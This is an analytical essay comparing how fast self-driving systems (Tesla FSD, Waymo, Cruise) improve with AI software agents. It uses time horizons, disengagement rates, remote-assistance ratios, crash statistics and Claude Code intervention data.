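A driverless car that can't work out what to do can get help from a person at an operations centre. Suppose a delivery van blocks one lane of a street and cones close the other. The car slows or stops, then sends the centre its camera images and a question, such as whether the road is closed. An assistant answers or suggests a path around the cones. The car's software checks that the path is clear and steers and brakes the car itself. If the suggestion fails, the company may have to send someone to move the car.

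A car keeps driving itself while it gets remote help, so a fleet could report no disengagements even if its cars requested help all day. If a remote operator has to take over the driving to keep the car safe, however, this is much the same event as a safety driver's takeover. Motorhead reports five cases in the latest federal crash data in which Tesla's remote operators intervened, and argues that these cases cast doubt on the company's claim to Level 4 automation.

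The best-known figures on requests for help come from Cruise. In November 2023, soon after California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, the company confirmed to CNBC that its cars needed remote assistance every four to five miles. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, said the cars received help 2% to 4% of the time in complex urban areas. Cruise had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

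These numbers are consistent. If a car needs help 4% of the time, an assistant who is always busy can look after 25 cars, or 50 if the figure is 2%. Cruise employed more assistants than this because requests don't arrive evenly, and a car blocking a junction can't wait long for help.

In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, though not all of the cars are on the road at once. The ratio doesn't show how often each car requests help, because one assistant could handle many short requests or a few long ones.

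Waymo's cars probably ask for help somewhere between every six miles and every 340 miles. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour that an assistant is on duty. If each assistant handled one request an hour, the cars would be asking for help every 340 miles. Waymo would be unlikely to keep 70 assistants on duty if they had fewer requests than that. If each request took a minute and the assistants never had a break, the cars would be asking every six miles.

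Even one request for help every 340 miles would mean more than 4,000 requests for each injury crash, so the same cars can be very safe and still need help several times a day. At METR's assumed city speed of 30 miles an hour, 340 miles takes 11 hours, which gives a 50% time horizon of about eight hours. Counting injury crashes as the failures instead gives a horizon of 34,000 hours. A fleet with Cruise's rate of help requests would have a horizon of about six minutes.

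Neither measure is clearly the right equivalent of a time horizon in software. A coding system that stops to ask its user a question hasn't completed the task alone, which favours counting requests. But a car may ask for confirmation of something it would have got right anyway. Companies can also change the number of requests by adjusting how confident the car has to be to proceed without asking.

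Averages also hide the days when many cars need help at once. With 70 assistants on duty, there would have been at least 14 stalled cars per assistant during the San Francisco blackout described earlier. A fleet that makes few requests on an ordinary day could still block streets across a city when the traffic lights fail.

The public can't yet track requests for help as it could track disengagements. California's new rules set licensing and training standards for remote staff, and the California DMV requires companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. But the reports companies must file cover immobilised cars, not the requests that remote assistants resolve.

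Passenger complaints are another measure of failures that don't cause injuries. In the last quarter of 2025, Waymo had one collision every 14,000 trips in California (7.1 per 100,000) and one complaint every 7,700 (13 per 100,000), according to Robotaxi Tracker's *Waymo 2025 deployment data*, which compiles the company's filings with the state. Most passengers whose car takes a bad route or stops for a minute presumably don't complain, so this count misses much of what an owner would log as a non-critical disengagement.

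### From disengagements to crashes

If there were a fixed number of critical disengagements for every crash, the tracker could predict how safe Teslas would be without a driver. Roth divides Tesla's figure of 5.3 million miles per major collision by the tracker's 1,950 miles per critical disengagement, which gives about 2,700 critical disengagements for every major collision.

The calculation is correct, but it can't predict unsupervised crashes. The 5.3-million-mile figure counts only the collisions that drivers failed to prevent. The ones they did prevent are among the 2,700 disengagements, and removing the driver would turn some of those into collisions. Using the ratio to convert takeovers into unsupervised crashes assumes that Teslas would crash no more often with nobody at the wheel, because multiplying 1,950 miles by 2,700 gives back the 5.3 million miles recorded with drivers.

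The rate of major collisions without human intervention depends on the share of critical disengagements that would have become major collisions. If that share is 1 in 1,000, the 2,700 critical disengagements over 5.3 million miles prevented 2.7 major collisions. Adding the one that happened anyway gives 3.7, or one every 1.4 million miles, which is better than Tesla's estimate for the average American vehicle. If the share is 1 in 100, the total is 28, or one every 190,000 miles, which is more than three times the average rate. The rate would equal the average at a share of about 1 in 380.

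Nobody has published that share for Tesla. Chen and colleagues estimated 2% to 8% for Waymo, but that figure can't be used for Tesla because it includes collisions of any severity and is based on data from trained safety drivers working under different reporting rules.

The two rates in Roth's ratio also come from different groups of drivers. Tesla's collision rate covers its whole North American fleet on FSD, including older cars and software, while the disengagement rate covers only drives on version 14 by a few hundred volunteers. If the volunteers are more patient than typical owners, or drive on easier roads, the ratio will be too low for the whole fleet.

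The ratio of critical disengagements to major collisions has also changed over time. Cars with Tesla's newer computer averaged 5.0 million miles per major collision from January to October 2025, when version 13 was in general use. Version 13.2 averaged 444 miles per critical disengagement, which gives about 11,000 critical disengagements per collision, four times Roth's figure. With Tesla's October 2026 report and the same 1,950 miles per critical disengagement, the ratio is about 3,100.

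The distance between critical disengagements more than quadrupled, while the distance between major collisions rose by about a fifth. The fleets don't match exactly because the later collision figure includes older cars, but this is unlikely to explain most of the difference. Many of the remaining collisions may be other drivers' fault, as with Waymo's, so better software would prevent only some of them. Alternatively, the software may be making fewer dangerous mistakes while the people supervising it pay less attention and catch a smaller share of them. Electrek describes how the former head of Uber's self-driving division wrecked his Tesla when FSD failed in a turn and he couldn't recover in time.

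Tesla could estimate the missing share by replaying its owners' takeovers in a simulator, as Waymo does with its safety drivers' takeovers. If about 1,000 replays produced no major collision, Tesla could conclude with 95% confidence that the share was below 1 in 330. Owners average one critical disengagement every 1,950 miles, so 1,000 of them would take about two million miles, which Tesla's fleet drives in less than two hours.

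## How far driving compares with digital tasks

Tesla's version 14.3 has a 50% time horizon of about 30 hours if only critical disengagements count, compared with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in software. That probably doesn't make the car the more capable system, because most adults can drive but few could complete a 12-hour programming task. METR deliberately leaves expertise out of its scale. David Rein, a METR researcher, said in the podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that they hoped to measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires.

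Horizons also differ greatly between domains for the same kind of system. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. On tests where a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen, horizons in 2025 were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software, partly because models clicked in the wrong place, but METR found that they were growing about as fast. A handicap can therefore shorten a horizon without slowing its growth. Some differences between driving and software affect neither the length of a horizon nor its growth, but only how useful a horizon of a given length is.

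### Why longer tasks are harder

A programmer who chooses the wrong database design in the first hour of a long software task may not discover the problem until the sixth. By contrast, the second hour of a drive mostly repeats the first, with more junctions and more chances to meet something unusual.

Longer tasks aren't always much harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for such a large difference in length. METR suspects that the number of steps needed to answer a question hardly depends on the video's length. It excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. Driving is well above that threshold if the failure rate is constant, because doubling the length of a drive then at least doubles the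 odds of failure. But METR assumed a constant rate rather than measuring it.

Researchers disagree about whether an AI agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a software task. Ord concluded in 2026 that it falls. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026; a different Zhao from the one who tested growth models on Waymo's record) shows that METR's success curve can't settle the question, because constant, falling or rising risk could each produce the same curve if some tasks are harder than others of the same length.

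Repeated attempts at the same task help show whether an AI system fails by chance or because certain tasks are too hard for it. Suppose a system succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks. If it has a 50% chance on every task, two attempts at the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, both attempts will succeed half the time. METR's data are closer to the second case. All the attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

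After allowing for such differences in difficulty, Zhao finds signs that risk rises within a task for the five leading models in METR's original data. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. It could also mean only that human time is a loose measure of difficulty.

Settling the question would require testing the same task at several lengths. An hour's drive allows this because its first ten minutes are also a ten-minute drive, but the first ten minutes of an eight-hour programming project are not a complete project.

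Halving a car's failure rate doubles its horizon. If risk does rise during software tasks, doubling a software horizon takes a larger cut in the risk of failure. In Zhao's model, the agreement between repeated attempts implies a cut of about two-thirds. Software would then be improving even faster relative to driving than the doubling times suggest. Dependence between steps can lower software horizons, but it is a poor explanation for slow growth in driving.

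### Second attempts, deadlines and damage

A software agent can run its program, read the error message and fix the mistake within one attempt. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes transcripts in which newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed. Recovering from mistakes therefore lengthens software horizons, and improvements in recovery have helped them grow. A car can recover from a wrong turn by finding another route, but it can't undo running a red light.

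A user can also run the whole task twice. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of the two would succeed 75% of the time. A second attempt helps much less than that, because a system that fails a task once tends to fail it again. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that requiring four successes in a row shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. Combined with METR's usual slope, that implies about a 59% chance of at least one success in two attempts. METR scores single attempts, so being able to retry makes a system more useful but doesn't change its measured horizon. Someone also still has to work out which attempt succeeded.

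The time available for each decision affects how long the time horizon is. Rein told Filan that METR allowed models about 8 million tokens (short pieces of text) for longer tasks, or roughly six Bibles' worth. In many of METR's setups, the model proposes several actions and reviews them before choosing one. A car approaching a junction at 30 miles an hour covers 44 feet every second and has to act before it gets there.

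Whether a mistake can be undone has no effect on either horizon as METR calculates it. A crash and a near miss each end a run of successful driving, just as a failed program counts once whether it deletes a customer's records or prints the wrong date. But the risk of irreversible mistakes does affect how reliable a system must be before anyone will use it without supervision.

Serious mistakes seem rarer in software than in driving. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible (emailing a customer, for example). Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the actions and couldn't see everything its customers' systems did. Mistakes are also much more serious in software that runs a bank or a hospital than in the average case.

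Partial reliability is also far more useful in software than in driving. If a task takes a programmer an hour and checking the agent's work takes ten minutes, an agent that succeeds half the time reduces the average to 40 minutes, even if the programmer starts again after every failure. Continuing from the agent's half-finished program may save more time. A driverless taxi that completes half its trips is worthless, because a passenger can't discard a failed trip as a programmer can discard failed code. This difference concerns only usefulness, but it explains why a 30-hour horizon in driving can be less valuable than a one-hour horizon in software.

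### Rare situations and the march of nines

The best-known explanation for slow progress in driving comes from Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had taken a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014 and thought the technology was close. He described the remaining work as a "march of nines". A system has one nine if it works 90% of the time, two at 99% and three at 99.9%. He said that each nine takes the same amount of work, and that Tesla had gained perhaps two or three during his five years there.

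Each nine cuts failures tenfold, which means the distance between failures doubles about 3.3 times. Karpathy's rough recollection of two or three nines in five years would therefore mean a doubling every six to nine months. That is much faster than METR's result for Tesla and close to the tracker's figures since version 13. If each nine takes the same amount of work and the work continues at the same pace, the distance between failures grows exponentially. The march of nines can therefore explain why a product comes so long after a good demonstration, but not why the doubling time is long.

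Rare situations would slow the growth in miles between interventions if each tenfold cut in the failure rate took more work than the last. If a car fails once every 1,000 miles and half of its failures happen at two types of junction, engineers can double the distance between failures by fixing how it handles those two. If 500 different rare situations cause all the failures, each appearing once in 500,000 miles, engineers must fix 250 of them for the same gain.

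The best reply is that engineers don't have to fix failures one at a time. Patel suggested that models with some common sense could respond correctly to a person waving traffic down another road without being specifically trained to. He thought developers had spent much of the past decade on basic perception, which newer AI models now provide with almost no extra work. Karpathy questioned how much work the models save and said they still had many gaps.

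Tesla's record slightly favours Patel. Miles per critical disengagement rose faster after version 13, when the easy failures should already have been gone. But the small gain from version 14.2 to 14.3 is what we would expect if the remaining failures were getting harder to remove. Rare situations are a good reason to expect a long wait for unsupervised driving, but a weaker explanation for the slow growth METR found in 2025.

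### Computing power in the car

A car has to make decisions quickly on a computer that fits inside it. Patel suggested that this forces self-driving companies to use small models, perhaps with tens of millions of parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), though he said he didn't know the real figure. Karpathy roughly agreed and added that companies serving millions of office workers would also have to limit response times.

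This could affect how fast the time horizon grows as well as how long it is. Software developers can improve results by giving a model more time to reason or by moving it to better hardware in a data centre. Neither is possible for a car already on the road. Teslas with the older computer hardly improved between software versions 11.4.4 and 12.6.4.

The car's computer doesn't explain slow growth among cars whose computers still have room for better software. Newer Teslas are the best evidence of this, because the fourfold gain between versions 13 and 14 came without a new computer. Tesla can also use as much computing power as it can afford to train the model before installing it. The car's computer probably does limit how good a particular Tesla can become, and makes progress come in steps when new hardware arrives.

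### Feedback from the road

Software developers can run thousands of attempts at a task in parallel and score them automatically. Kwa points out in METR's notes on time horizons that any task a computer can score can also be used to train a model. Self-driving cars provide less feedback as they improve, because each failure takes more miles to find. Zoox had only 20 disengagements to learn from in its California testing in 2025. Karpathy told Patel that working with "bits" was a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world.

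But the slow growth METR found was at Tesla, which has plenty of miles. Owners drive about 26 million miles a day with FSD. Even a situation that arises once in 100,000 miles should occur about 260 times a day, and at the tracker's average for version 14, the fleet would have more than 13,000 critical disengagements a day. Tesla lacks reliable labels, though. A takeover shows what the driver did but not whether it was necessary, and Tesla still has to find the cases worth learning from.

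Slow feedback may therefore explain more about companies with small test fleets. It probably mattered more for Tesla in earlier years, when fewer owners had the software. Simulation can speed up feedback for every company, as long as the simulated drivers and pedestrians behave realistically.

### Measuring the leader instead of Tesla

The commenter who wanted Kwa's early draft to track the best system described Tesla's self-driving as "a longstanding, notorious failure" and asked for Waymo's figures. Kwa replied that he would love to have them, but that Waymo published only crash and injury data, apparently going back only to September 2024. He had seen claims such as one disengagement every 17,000 miles, but didn't believe them without a precise definition.

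In the final version, METR called Waymo's probable lead a bigger problem than owners' choice of roads. It added that Waymo had claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, long before autonomous driving earned much money. California's reports had a legal definition, but Kwa had good reason to leave them out because of their flaws.

The objection is correct about the level of the horizon. Roth estimates that Waymo's cars drive 30,000 city miles between disengagements. At 30 miles an hour, that gives a horizon of about 700 hours, compared with 20 hours for Tesla's version 14.3.

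It is much less clear that measuring Waymo would make growth look faster. Waymo reported 5,600 miles per disengagement in 2017, almost three times the tracker's average for Tesla's version 14 in 2026. If those figures were comparable, METR's rule of keeping only record-setters would exclude every Tesla version, and the trend line would start much higher. Waymo's reported average then doubled only about every four and a half years until 2025. Those reports understate Waymo's progress, but they are not evidence that its horizon grew as fast as software's. Tesla's horizon may even have grown faster than Waymo's because Tesla was catching up.

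### Benchmarks and everyday use

Part of the gap may come from how researchers choose what to measure. Driving was the only domain in METR's comparison that did not come from a benchmark. METR acknowledged that people may design benchmarks for fields where they expect progress within months, which would make digital skills in general appear to improve faster than they do. A benchmark for a field that didn't improve for five years would be unpopular. Kwa says in METR's later notes that METR mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but may be able to do in one or two years.

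Rein also told Filan that METR focuses on software because AI developers concentrate on it and programs are easy to score. The fast growth in software time horizons can be real but unusual. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, repeats researcher Tamay Besiroglu's warning that if people had measured AI by its ability at chess, they would have credited the computers of the early 1990s with horizons of hours or days.

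It is unclear whether this selection affects the time horizon's growth rate or only its level. In the comments on Ho's essay, one reader expected slower progress on benchmarks closer to economic value. Kwa predicted that these benchmarks would be harder by a constant factor, with progress at similar rates. The slower growth in driving fits the reader's view better, but one domain isn't enough to tell whether it comes from measuring real use or from something particular to cars.

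It would be fairer to compare driving with software measured in use, and Anthropic has published some figures for its programming agent, Claude Code. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. At that pace, interventions per session would halve about every five and a half months, which is slower than the recent trend on METR's software tasks and similar to Tesla's trend since version 13. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

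Four months of data from one company's employees can't establish a trend, and the sessions may have become longer or more ambitious. In other Claude Code data, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. These are also running times, so they can't be compared directly with METR's horizons.

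People intervene in software tasks for reasons as mixed as those behind disengagements in a car. When people interrupted Claude Code, 32% did so to correct it or supply missing technical context, 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they had enough help to continue by themselves, much like a driver who takes over to park. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that the gap between driving and software would shrink if researchers measured both in everyday use.

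### A 99% horizon for software

Comparing the two fields at 50% reliability also leaves out the higher reliability that matters most for a car. Software has no measured 99% horizon, so any estimate depends on which curve is extended to that level. The next table extends different curves for Claude Opus 4.6 and compares the results with Tesla's version 14.3. The "falling failure rate" rows use the ends of the range Zhao reports from Gus Hamilton's curves for leading models.

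| System | Assumed curve | 50% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla 14.3, critical disengagements only | Constant failure rate | 30 hours | 26 minutes |
| Tesla 14.3, all disengagements | Constant failure rate | 0.7 hours | 36 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constant failure rate | 12 hours | 10 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Slightly falling failure rate | 12 hours | 6.5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | METR's usual slope | 12 hours | 3.6 minutes |
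| Claude Opus 4.6 | Steeply falling failure rate | 12 hours | 37 seconds |

The software results differ by a factor of 17, although every row starts from the same 50% horizon. Ho made a similar calculation in 2025, when the best 50% horizon was about an hour, and got a 99% horizon of less than a minute. He cited self-driving cars as the classic example of a task that needs such high reliability.

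Tesla's 26-minute figure has a firmer basis than the figures for software tasks. It is about the length of an average drive in the tracker, and 99.0% of the drives on version 14.3 had no critical disengagement. Each drive by an owner also adds a test, whereas someone has to design each software task.

In METR's notes, Kwa gives a figure of 300 tasks per band of task lengths, without deriving it. The figure matches the rule of three, by which 300 successes without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. A single failure would raise that limit to 1.6%. Six bands would require 1,800 tasks, while METR's entire suite in early 2026 had 228.

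Flawed tasks are an even bigger obstacle. If 2% of the tasks are impossible because of mistakes in the instructions or scoring, a perfect system gets 98%, and every system's 99% horizon comes out as zero. Unnecessary takeovers have the same effect in driving. If owners needlessly took over on one drive in 50 and marked each takeover as critical, a car that never made a mistake would complete only 98% of its drives.

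Measuring the 99% horizon directly would show whether progress on software tasks also slows once only rare failures remain. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives some reason to doubt that it does. Its 80% horizons were shorter than its 50% horizons but grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 204 days compared with 207. However, METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not independent measurements, and Kwa and colleagues couldn't confidently measure even a 95% horizon.

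If software's 99% horizon also doubled every four months, driving's slower growth would need an explanation specific to cars. If it doubled every year, the gap could mostly come from comparing software at 50% reliability with driving at a much higher reliability. If the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's original model, a system's 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after its 50% horizon does. Six doublings take two years at the recent pace for software and ten years at the pace METR first found for Tesla.

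### Fewer interventions, the same amount of work

Even a reliable measure of interventions doesn't show how much human work a system saves. Kwa argues in METR's notes that doubling a time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI system that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention may take longer. To estimate the work saved, researchers would need to know how long people spend giving instructions, waiting, checking results and doing the remaining work themselves.

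Supervised driving is an extreme case, because nearly all the work is checking. Owners averaged about four critical disengagements per 1,750 miles on version 13.2, compared with one on version 14.3. If each takeover takes ten seconds, the improvement saves about 30 seconds over 44 hours of driving, but the owner still has to watch the road the whole time.

Supervising a car also becomes harder as its failures become rarer, because people's attention drifts when nothing happens. Fred Lambert, writing in Electrek, connects his own growing complacency to this problem, which researchers have called the "ironies of automation" since the 1980s. He says a driver needs five to eight seconds to re-engage mentally. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels 440 to 700 feet in that time.

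Suppose a car's dangerous mistakes fall from one every 1,000 miles to one every 2,000, but its driver pays less attention and misses 20% of them instead of 10%. Either way, one mistake gets past the driver every 10,000 miles. The driver intervenes less often but has no less work to do, and the car is no safer. Declining attention may be one reason Tesla's major collisions have fallen much less than its critical disengagements.

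Lambert blames Tesla's marketing as well as human psychology. When someone asked Musk whether FSD allows texting while driving, he said it did, "depending on context of surrounding traffic". Tesla's terms, however, require full supervision. According to Lambert, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has urged carmakers to redesign such systems to guard against inattention.

Programmers don't seem to respond to better automation quite as drivers do. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They may have moved from approving every action to stepping in when something looks wrong. They can also leave the agent running and review its work later,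 when they are alert, whereas a driver has to notice a mistake as it happens.

The large saving in driving comes when a company removes the driver. Waymo has about one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars, while supervised driving needs one person in each car. Karpathy told Patel that driverless fleets had moved the person out of sight more than removed them. Kwa's argument then applies to the remote assistants. If Waymo's cars needed help half as often but each remaining problem took twice as long to resolve, the company would still need all 70 assistants.
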